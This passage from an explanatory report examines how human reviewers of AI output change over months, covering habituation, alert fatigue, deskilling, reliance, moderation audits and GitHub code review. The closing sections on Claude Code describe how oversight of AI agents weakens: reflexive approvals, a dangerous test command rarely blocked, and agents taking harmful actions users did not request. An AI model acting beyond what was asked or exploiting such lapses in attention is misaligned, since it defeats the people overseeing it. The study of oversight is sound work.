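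## What changes in reviewers over weeks and months?

The radiologists checking for lung clots came to accept more of the AI's reports, but reviewers can change in other ways over months. They may learn from their mistakes, stop noticing warnings they have seen many times, or lose skills they no longer practise. Some of these changes raise accuracy and others lower it, so the overall effect depends on which are strongest in a particular job.

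### Learning from mistakes

People learn most easily from practice when they find out whether they were right, and breast-screening readers often don't find out. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* explains that clinical audits mainly inform screening services, not individual readers, so readers find it hard to identify their own errors. Test sets partly solve this problem by showing readers their result on every case as soon as they finish.

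The study followed 41 readers in New South Wales and compared each reader's cancer detection rate in the two years before and the two years after the year of their first test set. The median rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 cases, a change just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Detection rose for 28 readers and fell for 13.

Readers who caught more cancers in the test tended to improve more at work (a correlation of 0.69), but so did readers who wrongly flagged more healthy cases. The table gives the two groups' median test scores and the d′ and c calculated from them.

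| | Hit rate in the test | False-alarm rate in the test | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 readers who improved at work | 92.5% | 33.5% | 1.87 | −0.51 |
| 13 readers who declined at work | 85% | 17% | 1.99 | −0.04 |

The two groups were about equally good at telling cancers from healthy cases, but the improvers were more willing to flag a case. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on that willingness, had almost no correlation with later improvement (0.07). The test may therefore have identified readers who were becoming more willing to recall women, rather than readers who had become better at telling cancers from healthy cases. However, in earlier work by the same team, readers who took test sets went on to detect more cancers while recalling fewer women, which suggests real learning.

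Regression to the mean could also explain much of the change. A reader who was unlucky for two years will probably do better in the next two without learning anything, and a lucky reader will probably do worse. The improvers rose from a median of 52.7 per 10,000 to 62.4, while the decliners fell from 61.8 to 54.8, so each group ended near where the other had started. At the median workload of 3,784 cases a year, a reader would find about 44 cancers in two years. Chance alone would typically shift that reader's rate by about 12 per 10,000 between two-year periods, which is more than the change in either group's median.

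Regression to the mean explains the correlation with test scores less easily, because the test used different cases. But the study had no comparison group. In another analysis, the team found that among readers of at least 2,000 cases a year, those who took test sets improved compared with colleagues who had not, though readers who take such tests may also be keener to improve.

The insurance reviewers have less to learn from, because they hear about their false alarms but not their misses. They can learn from this feedback which oddities are harmless, but not which errors they have been missing. Suppose a reviewer doesn't know that a policy stops covering a house that has stood empty for 60 days. The reviewer will approve every summary that overlooks this rule and won't hear that any of those approvals were wrong.

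Even without feedback on the errors they miss, reviewers can become faster with practice and more familiar with the mistakes they catch. Among people who did learn of their misses, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more errors within about an hour, and one group of airport screeners did so over four months.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

Software for reviewing AI output often shows the same warning or asks for the same approval many times a day. People respond less to things they see repeatedly, which psychologists call *habituation*. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a theory of habituation in which people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it, then unconsciously compare later warnings with that model. If a new warning matches, they pay less attention to it and rely on what they remember.

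In one of two experiments, people lay in a brain scanner each day of a working week and looked at 260 warnings while a camera tracked their eyes. Brain activity and eye movements both showed attention falling within each session and over the week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Attention fell less when the warnings kept changing in appearance, for instance by turning red or jiggling.

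The other experiment measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank three apps each weekday from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four risky permissions, such as recording through the microphone at any time. The list's design stayed the same for some students and kept changing for others.

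Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the changing design rejected 76%, and those with the fixed design rejected 55%.

The students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, and a one-day test at that pace would have missed nearly all of the decline. In the researchers' statistical model, each warning in the fixed design lowered the odds of rejecting the next risky app by about 2.7%. Ignoring the recovery after breaks, this implies that the chance of rejecting a risky app fell from about 89% to 88% over the first day, and to 54% by the 71st warning, the average number that students saw in three weeks.

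Showing more warnings in a session reveals habituation sooner, but Vance and colleagues note that people may habituate differently when the same number of warnings is spread over a longer time. They still consider laboratory studies useful substitutes for field studies because the overall pattern was similar. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) reached the same conclusion about single-session studies after a five-day experiment, reported in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*.

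That conclusion is well supported for comparisons between methods. The changing design held people's attention better than the fixed one, both in earlier single-session studies and over five days. People also obeyed it more over three weeks. But the laboratory sessions measured attention, so they could not have predicted that students would end up rejecting 55% of the risky apps.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true for students who saw the changing design, and they mostly kept obeying the warnings. False alarms therefore don't explain the gap between the groups, but students with the changing design also became less careful, and either cause could explain that decline. The distinction matters to employers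 because redesigning a warning will not help for long if reviewers have correctly learned that it is usually wrong.

### Repeated alerts in clinics

Doctors receive far more alerts than those students did. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. Each typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the warnings.

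The researchers compared two explanations for *alert fatigue*. If clinicians become desensitised to an alert, they should respond to it well at first and then gradually less. If they are overloaded, they should respond less when they receive more alerts, however new those alerts are.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per appointment, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But when the researchers tracked six newly introduced reminders among 46 clinicians, acceptance did not decline over time.

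Neither finding is conclusive. A clinician who ignores a vaccine reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, so ignoring reminders may cause repetition as well as result from it. Clinicians who already received 4,000 reminders a year may have been so used to them that they responded weakly to a new, similar-looking one from its first day, which could explain the lack of a decline.

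Ancker and colleagues also cite a study that did find a decline. Doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The decline among the students with the fixed design was much faster, at 32 points in three weeks. A team therefore can't apply the rate of habituation for one kind of alert to another.

For the insurance team, the overload result is the easier one to test in a short session. If the AI system marks ten doubtful statements in every summary, the team could compare reviewers' responses with those of colleagues who see only the two most doubtful statements marked. Only a longer test can show whether reviewers still respond to the two marks in the fifth month.

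### Do people lose skills when AI does part of the work?

Reviewers who rely on AI may practise the underlying task less and get worse at it, which researchers call *deskilling*. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after a period of using it.

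That study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

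The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The drop is too large to put down to chance, but the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Adjusting for the reason for each colonoscopy would not fully correct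 for this, because the reason was unknown for 37% of the patients.

The results on days with AI also suggest that something besides unaided skill had changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. A combined analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so one might have expected a higher rate. Perhaps the patients had fewer adenomas, the AI helped less than it had in trials, or the doctors searched less carefully even with AI. A comparison group of centres that had not adopted AI would have helped distinguish these explanations.

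The published counts also show that the drop was uneven.

| | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All four | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large drops at the two centres with the highest initial rates. It less easily explains the fall in the average, because the researchers did not choose the four centres for having had an unusually good three months.

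Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. A doctor with twice as many patients might have hurried. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction were chosen at random.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the drop, if real, may reflect doctors moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their work as generating a hypothesis for better trials to test.

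### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

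| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The result does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Skill loss is even harder to detect among the less experienced doctors, because they were still learning. On average, they were about seven months past their first colonoscopy in the study during the first phase and 24 months past it during the last. Improvement from ordinary practice over those 17 months could have hidden some harm caused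 by the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If people search less actively while they are used to having help, they may start searching actively again once the help is gone for good. The Polish result would then reflect a temporary change of habit rather than a lasting loss of skill.

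A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect, because AI was available in half the examination rooms throughout. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those with high detection rates at the start kept improving in the rooms without AI. Three years of practice may have offset some loss of skill, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) fairly describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent.

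All three studies tested whether doctors could find growths without AI, not how well they oversee it. To catch the AI's errors, a doctor has to notice a growth that the software failed to mark, or recognise that a mark is wrong. A loss of unaided skill would probably make it harder to notice growths the AI missed, but might have little effect on rejecting false marks. The detection rates on days with AI, like the combined figures from breast screening, can't show how well doctors do either.

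Another published letter on the Polish study, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites evidence more relevant to oversight. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled less across the image when AI was marking growths. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the marks and search less themselves. A doctor who does that will rarely find what the AI has missed. Researchers can detect this narrowing of attention in a single session, but they can't tell from one session whether it gets worse or carries over to days without AI.

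The insurance reviewers' risk of losing skill depends on what they did before. An experienced claims handler who now only checks AI-written summaries might gradually get worse at working out what a policy covers. Someone hired as a reviewer may never have learned to do this, so a before-and-after comparison would show no loss.

### Drifting towards the AI's advice or away from it

Reviewers who keep their skills may still change how often they act on their own judgement. The radiologists checking for lung clots came to follow the AI's advice more often, and programmers have also become more willing to approve AI-written code as they gained experience with it.

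Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, returned to their old habits after a 2011 law required them to consider a statistical score when deciding whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. The score estimated the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit another crime. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases from the state. The law significantly changed how judges set bail and slightly increased the number of people released, but both effects faded over time.

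An early test would thus have overestimated the scores' long-term influence but underestimated the lung-clot AI's. In general, how much people rely on a new tool in the first few weeks is probably a poor guide to how much they will rely on it later, because they are still reacting to its novelty or to the instruction to use it.

The two groups may have moved in different directions partly because judges could more easily see when they had followed bad advice. If a judge releases a defendant with a low score who then commits a serious crime, the mistake is obvious, but nobody finds out if a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. Judges therefore see the score's failures more clearly than its successes. A radiologist who accepts a false report of a clot seldom gets such clear evidence that the AI was wrong. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two tools also differed in accuracy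 and in how easily people could check them.

When reviewers judge an AI system by the errors they catch, growing trust can reinforce itself. If 2% of summaries are faulty and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the system appears to be wrong 1.6% of the time. If the reviewer starts to skim and catches only 40%, the apparent error rate falls to 0.8%. The system now looks twice as reliable, which seems to justify skimming. Feedback would break this cycle if it covered missed errors, but not if it covered only false alarms.

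A change in reliance can raise or lower accuracy. Reviewers who become quicker to accept the AI's sound work may have more time for doubtful cases. Those who gradually stop relying on a good tool lose its benefit but are also less exposed to its mistakes. In Kentucky, the rise in releases had brought more missed court dates and more crime before trial, so the return to old habits had both benefits and drawbacks.

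### Incentives and accountability

Reviewers may also stop checking because it takes effort and seems to achieve nothing. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises theoretical work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. As an AI system becomes more reliable, reviewers spend more of their effort confirming correct work, and motivating them to keep checking carefully costs their employer more. The employer may rationally choose to accept occasional failures, delay adopting the system, or use a less reliable one that keeps reviewers alert.

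A simple calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose an employer pays a bonus, B, for each error a reviewer catches. If careful checking costs the reviewer extra effort worth e per item and raises the hit rate by h, and a share p of the items are faulty, the bonus makes careful checking worthwhile only if

B > e / (p × h)

Suppose a reviewer would want 50 cents per summary for the extra effort, which raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 80%. If 2% of summaries are faulty, the bonus must exceed $62.50 per error caught. If the AI improves so that only 0.2% are faulty, the bonus must exceed $625. A reviewer who is paid for catches and loses nothing for false alarms also has an incentive to flag everything, so the employer needs to charge for false alarms too.

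Planting known errors lowers the bonus needed, because reviewers then have more to find. If errors were planted in a further 2% of the summaries, the bonus would have to exceed only about $57. Bastani and Cachon also see value in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If the insurance system always copies dates correctly but often misreads exclusions, reviewers can concentrate on the exclusions.

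Employers can also hold reviewers accountable for their decisions without paying bonuses. In a flight simulation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer problems that the automated aid had failed to report, and were less likely to follow its wrong instructions. The experiment suggests that accountability improves checking in the short run, but does not show that the improvement lasts for months.

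Vance and colleagues' field experiment gives some reason to doubt that accountability keeps reviewers careful. The researchers had warned the students that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps, yet those who saw the fixed warning design were installing nearly half of the risky apps by the end. The study did not test the threat separately, but people may come to ignore a threat that is never carried out, just as they do a repeated warning. At work, reviewers are unlikely to face consequences for misses that nobody discovers. If their manager can see only how many items they process, accountability may even encourage them to skim.

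### Which changes could one session reveal?

The table brings these processes together. The time scales come from particular studies and could be quite different in other jobs.

| Process | Likely effect on accuracy | Time scale in the evidence | Could one session reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with feedback on misses | Higher hit rate, through better recognition or more flagging | Within an hour for coding tasks; possibly years in mammography | Early gains only |
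| Practice without feedback on misses | Faster work, with little reason to expect more errors caught | Not measured | Changes in speed, but not later changes in accuracy |
| Habituation to warnings | Fewer warnings heeded | Three weeks for phone warnings; 36 weeks for clinical trial alerts | Yes, if it includes many warnings, but not how fast it happens at work |
| Overload from too many alerts | Fewer alerts heeded | Present whenever alerts are numerous | Yes, if the number of alerts is realistic |
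| Skill loss | Possibly fewer errors noticed without help | Three months in Poland; no clear loss in Norway or Japan | No |
| Growing reliance on AI | More AI errors accepted, unless reviewers learn when to trust it | About a year for lung scans | Only the starting point |
| Fading reliance on AI | Less benefit from good advice and less harm from bad advice | Gradual, after the 2011 law in Kentucky | Only the starting point |
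| Weakening incentives to check | Less careful checking and more misses | Not measured | The immediate effect of an incentive, but not whether it lasts |

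## What do records of content moderation, code review and AI agent use show?

Social media companies, software projects and AI developers keep records of people who review content, code or the actions of AI agents over months of ordinary work. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment could, but they seldom show whether the decisions were right.

### How platforms check their moderators

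A content moderator decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. A moderator making 2,000 decisions a day would match the insurance reviewers' six-month total of 39,000 in four weeks.

A platform can estimate moderators' accuracy by having colleagues judge some of the same cases, by having experts audit a random sample, or by counting the decisions it reverses on appeal. All three methods can miss a serious decline in accuracy. Suppose a moderator sees 1,000 reported posts a day, 100 of which break the rules, and gradually becomes more reluctant to remove anything.

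| Invented example | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless posts removed | 18 of 900 | 4 of 900 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 82% | 94% |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 20 | 40 |

The moderator can tell the two kinds of post apart about as well as before (d′ is 2.9 in both months), but now misses twice as many violations. An audit of removals alone would show the share of correct removals rising from 82% to 94%. This share is called *precision* in moderation and positive predictive value in medicine. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains that precision is the figure platforms typically take from expert audits. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison all work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

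An audit of the posts left up would find the extra misses but, as with approved insurance summaries, would take a lot of reading. The platform would need to check many hundreds of posts per moderator to be confident that one person's miss rate had changed.

Having colleagues judge the same cases measures how often they agree. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) treats agreement as a sign that a decision fits the community's rules. Suppose two moderators review the same 100 violating posts and each catches 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 32 posts. If both misunderstand the same rule, they may agree on all 100 and miss the same 20.

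Expert auditors can share such misunderstandings, because they use the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they are checking. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Ames and colleagues of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which picked 5–10% of draft decisions at random for an extra review. Ames and colleagues found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often decisions were later sent back on appeal.

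Appeals at least come from users rather than from the platform. Agarwal and colleagues argue that successful appeals give a poor estimate of the total number of errors but a good minimum. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, it has conceded that at least 4.7% were wrong. If it had promised an error rate of no more than 3%, it would have broken that promise, however few of the affected users appealed. Some reversals may not be admissions of error, for instance because the user supplied new evidence, but the error rate would still exceed 3% even if this were true of 36% of them.

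The same reasoning gives a minimum for misses. If a platform leaves a post up and then removes it after a user reports it, with no new evidence or change of policy, the platform has in effect admitted that it missed a violation.

A low count is weak evidence in either case. A platform could reduce its reversals simply by rejecting more appeals. In the example above, wrongful removals fall from 18 a day to four, so successful appeals would probably fall too, even though the moderator's misses double.

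### Reversals and accuracy figures in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions and makes platforms publish figures about them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

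The 30% covers only appealed decisions, and people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate across all decisions may differ. Suppose users appeal one decision in 20. The overall error rate would be 1.5% if every unappealed decision was right, and 11% if a tenth of them were wrong.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed. Over the 12 months to March 2026, one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it could see the content. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre overturned 70% of 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech.

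The hate speech figure is unusual because it concerns misses, which appeals against removals can't reveal. But these are cases that users cared enough about to take to an outside body, so they aren't typical of moderators' work. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, so a change in the percentage overturned could just reflect different people complaining about different things.

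Platforms must also report how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports in a standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows some of the platforms' self-reported figures. Recall is another name for the hit rate.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
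|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube, users' content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures can all be right if violations are so rare that missing half of them barely affects accuracy. YouTube's recall is so low that the company probably counted something different from the others. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify how platforms should calculate accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturns, which has the same weakness as a count of reversals.

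None of these figures describe human moderators separately. A platform's overall reversal rate mixes decisions by people and software, so it can't show whether the people became more or less accurate.

### Professional moderators and repeated falsehoods

No public study appears to have tracked the same professional moderators' accuracy for months. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 166 moderators and followed up three months later, but it measured their mental health rather than their decisions. Platforms could do such a study with records they already hold, if they audited enough of each moderator's work.

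Some moderators have told journalists that they came to believe conspiracy theories they were moderating. People in general are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also happens to professional moderators. The study recruited 199 people, mostly from India and the Philippines, who worked for TaskUs, a company that moderates content for major technology firms.

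During their working day, the moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of the same 16 headlines and 32 new ones, half of them false. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines and 45.3% of the new ones as true, a difference of 3.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 7.1%.

Repetition increased the moderators' belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount, so it did not make them measurably worse at telling the two apart. In a job that involves removing falsehoods, this would appear as a higher criterion for removal, and moderators would remove fewer claims, both true and false.

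In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some participants rated the headlines' accuracy from the start instead of how interesting they were. For this group, repetition did not make the false headlines more believable. Moderators may have similar protection at work, since their job is to judge posts, but someone checking a video for violence may never consider whether its claims are true.

Lin and colleagues warn that the effect could build up as moderators see the same falsehoods repeatedly. They cite evidence that it grows with repetition, but each of their own experiments took place in one sitting. A test over several months would need both familiar and new false claims, because moderators might remain good at rejecting the new ones.

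### Crowd workers over three to nine months

The best public record of people doing short, repetitive judgement tasks for months comes from a related kind of work, small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied workers there who wrote descriptions of images or questions and answers about them, and others who checked whether the questions and answers were correct. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, from the beginning to the end of their time on the job.

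| Work | Period | How the researchers measured accuracy | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions | 9 months | Other workers' majority vote | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 3 months | Other workers' majority vote | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 3 months | Agreement with the majority | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Average accuracy barely changed, while the time for each check fell from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds. Early accuracy also predicted later accuracy well. For people who had written questions and answers for at least 200 tasks, the researchers used each person's accuracy on the first five tasks, about 20 minutes' work, to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks. The average error was 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 when the researchers predicted the group average for everyone.

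This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict a person's accuracy from a short test. However, these people were writing, while employers need to know whether reviewers will keep catching other people's mistakes.

The evidence about the checkers is weaker than it looks because the majority judged about 88% of the questions and answers to be correct. A worker who approved every item unread would have agreed with the majority about 88% of the time, the same as the average checker. Most checkers surely read the items, but their agreement rate could have stayed the same if some had stopped.

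Workers could also leave whenever they liked. In an experiment, Hata and colleagues required some workers to get 96% of known-answer questions right and showed them their scores. Of the 267 workers in this group, 200 stopped working once their score fell below the threshold. If people with falling accuracy tend to leave, the average among those who remain can look stable. An employee assigned to review AI output can't leave as easily, so an employer may see declines that the crowdsourcing records don't contain.

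The median person in the checking group completed only 181 tasks, about nine hours' work at the researchers' estimate of three minutes per task.

### 207 days of reviewing AI-written code

The public record that comes closest to showing months of AI oversight is from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. There, AI coding agents propose changes, and people comment on them, ask for corrections or approve them. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes from AI agents. Their 11,429 reviews cover 207 days between January and July 2025.

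On average, the reviewers approved 30.5% of the time in the earlier half of their record and 36.6% in the later half. Approval rates rose for 52% of them, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%. The trend was clearer among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, whose approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth. A test based on their first few reviews would have underestimated their later approval rate by about 15 points.

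Yu and colleagues found no significant decline with experience in any of their measures of the written comments, although they had expected the comments to show declining effort as well. They measured the variety of words in each comment, how much information the words carried, how often the comment referred to specific parts of the code, and whether it asked a question or called for action. Average comment length also stayed at about 18 words.

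If a reviewer's comments stay equally good over time, that does not prove the reviewer has stayed careful, because approvals without comments leave no text to analyse. A reviewer could write a detailed comment on one change and approve the next two without reading them, and the quality of the comments would not drop.

Yu and colleagues did detect a change when they converted comments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but the changes varied from person to person. They suggest monitoring this difference as a sign of habituation, but a reviewer's comments could also change because the reviewer moved to another part of the project, such as from tests to documentation.

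### Why a rising approval rate does not show falling accuracy

The same rise in the approval rate can reflect better or worse checking, as with the radiologists who rejected fewer of the AI's reports of lung clots. The table starts with 1,000 changes, 400 of them sound, and shows three ways the approval rate could rise from 30.5% to 36.6%. Apart from those two rates, the numbers are invented.

| | Early reviews | Later: agents improve | Later: reviewers recognise sound work better | Later: reviewers check less carefully |
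|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes proposed | 400 | 496 | 400 | 400 |
| Sound changes approved | 275 | 341 | 336 | 275 |
| Faulty changes approved | 30 | 25 | 30 | 91 |
| Total approved | 305 | 366 | 366 | 366 |
| Share of faulty changes caught | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85% |

If the agents improve, fewer faulty changes get through review even though the reviewers are no more careful. If the reviewers check less carefully, three times as many get through.

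Yu and colleagues partly addressed these alternatives. Approval of changes written by people showed no clear trend over the same months in overlapping projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The link with experience also remained when the researchers took the date into account. This does not rule out better agents as the cause, because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers accept that the agents may have improved.

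Reviewers may also have chosen different work as they gained experience, since after a few months programmers know which jobs an agent does well and may give it more of those. The link with experience remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of each change, but even a three-line change can be difficult to judge.

The approval rate could also depend on how reviews are counted, since a reviewer may comment several times before approving a change. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, one review in three is an approval. If the agent responds better to the first comment and the reviewer then approves, the rate is one in two, even though the reviewer has approved one change in both cases.

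Yu and colleagues say the clearest test of these explanations would use defects discovered after approval, which their data do not include. Records of those defects would still be incomplete, because some defects take years to appear and many are never traced to a particular change.

### Do experienced users watch AI agents less?

AI agent software can record every permission request and interruption. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of these permissions changes with experience. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often,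 in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

Fewer approvals suggest less oversight and more interruptions suggest more, but both could result from experienced users moving from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. A user who approves each action in advance can refuse a bad one and so seldom needs to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt if it goes wrong.

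Whether this makes them better overseers depends on what they notice and how quickly. A programmer who interrupts an agent that is writing the wrong function loses a few minutes' work, but one who interrupts just after the agent has deleted a database is too late to prevent the deletion.

The increase in interruptions may not mean that users are watching more closely, because experienced users' turns may contain more actions. If new users' turns average ten actions, interrupting 5% of turns means five interruptions per 1,000 actions. If experienced users' turns average 20 actions, interrupting 9% of turns means 4.5 interruptions per 1,000 actions.

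Some of the fall in approvals may also have little to do with trust. Anthropic notes that users had to approve every action unless they changed the settings, and some may have taken a while to set up the software as they wanted it. People who have used the agent 750 times may also have been more willing to trust it from the beginning than those who gave up after ten sessions.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, hypothesizes that people who watch an agent and interrupt it when needed pay less attention to its individual permission requests, and that they review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. It leaves both hypotheses to later research. Only 20% of the developers kept logs of the agent's actions or audited them, so most would have had difficulty checking afterwards what they had allowed.

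### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which Anthropic presents as evidence that they examine plans more closely than single commands. Focusing on plans may be sensible if the agent follows them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A user who relies on the plan and then approves every command will miss any command that departs from it. The percentages for plans and commands are also hard to compare, because people may reject a plan just because they prefer a different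 design.

Anthropic has better evidence of inattention from a single-session experiment. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them blocked it. Anthropic knew the right answer in every case, but it doesn't know the right answers for the ordinary requests behind the 97%.

Repeated approvals also poorly predict what a user would approve next time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that their decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it suited the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. It advises designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A programmer who has allowed the agent to delete temporary files 50 times may still want to be asked before it deletes anything on a company server.

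By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had nevertheless created a lasting rule that let certain commands run without an approval request. Such rules change the approval rate even if the user's judgement stays the same. Suppose a user rejects three of 100 requests. If a new rule removes 50 routine requests and the user still rejects the same three, the rejection rate rises from 3% to 6%.

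Anthropic also compared manual approval with *auto mode*, in which a second AI system blocks risky actions. The company had a model rate the harm in sessions that its safety software had already flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

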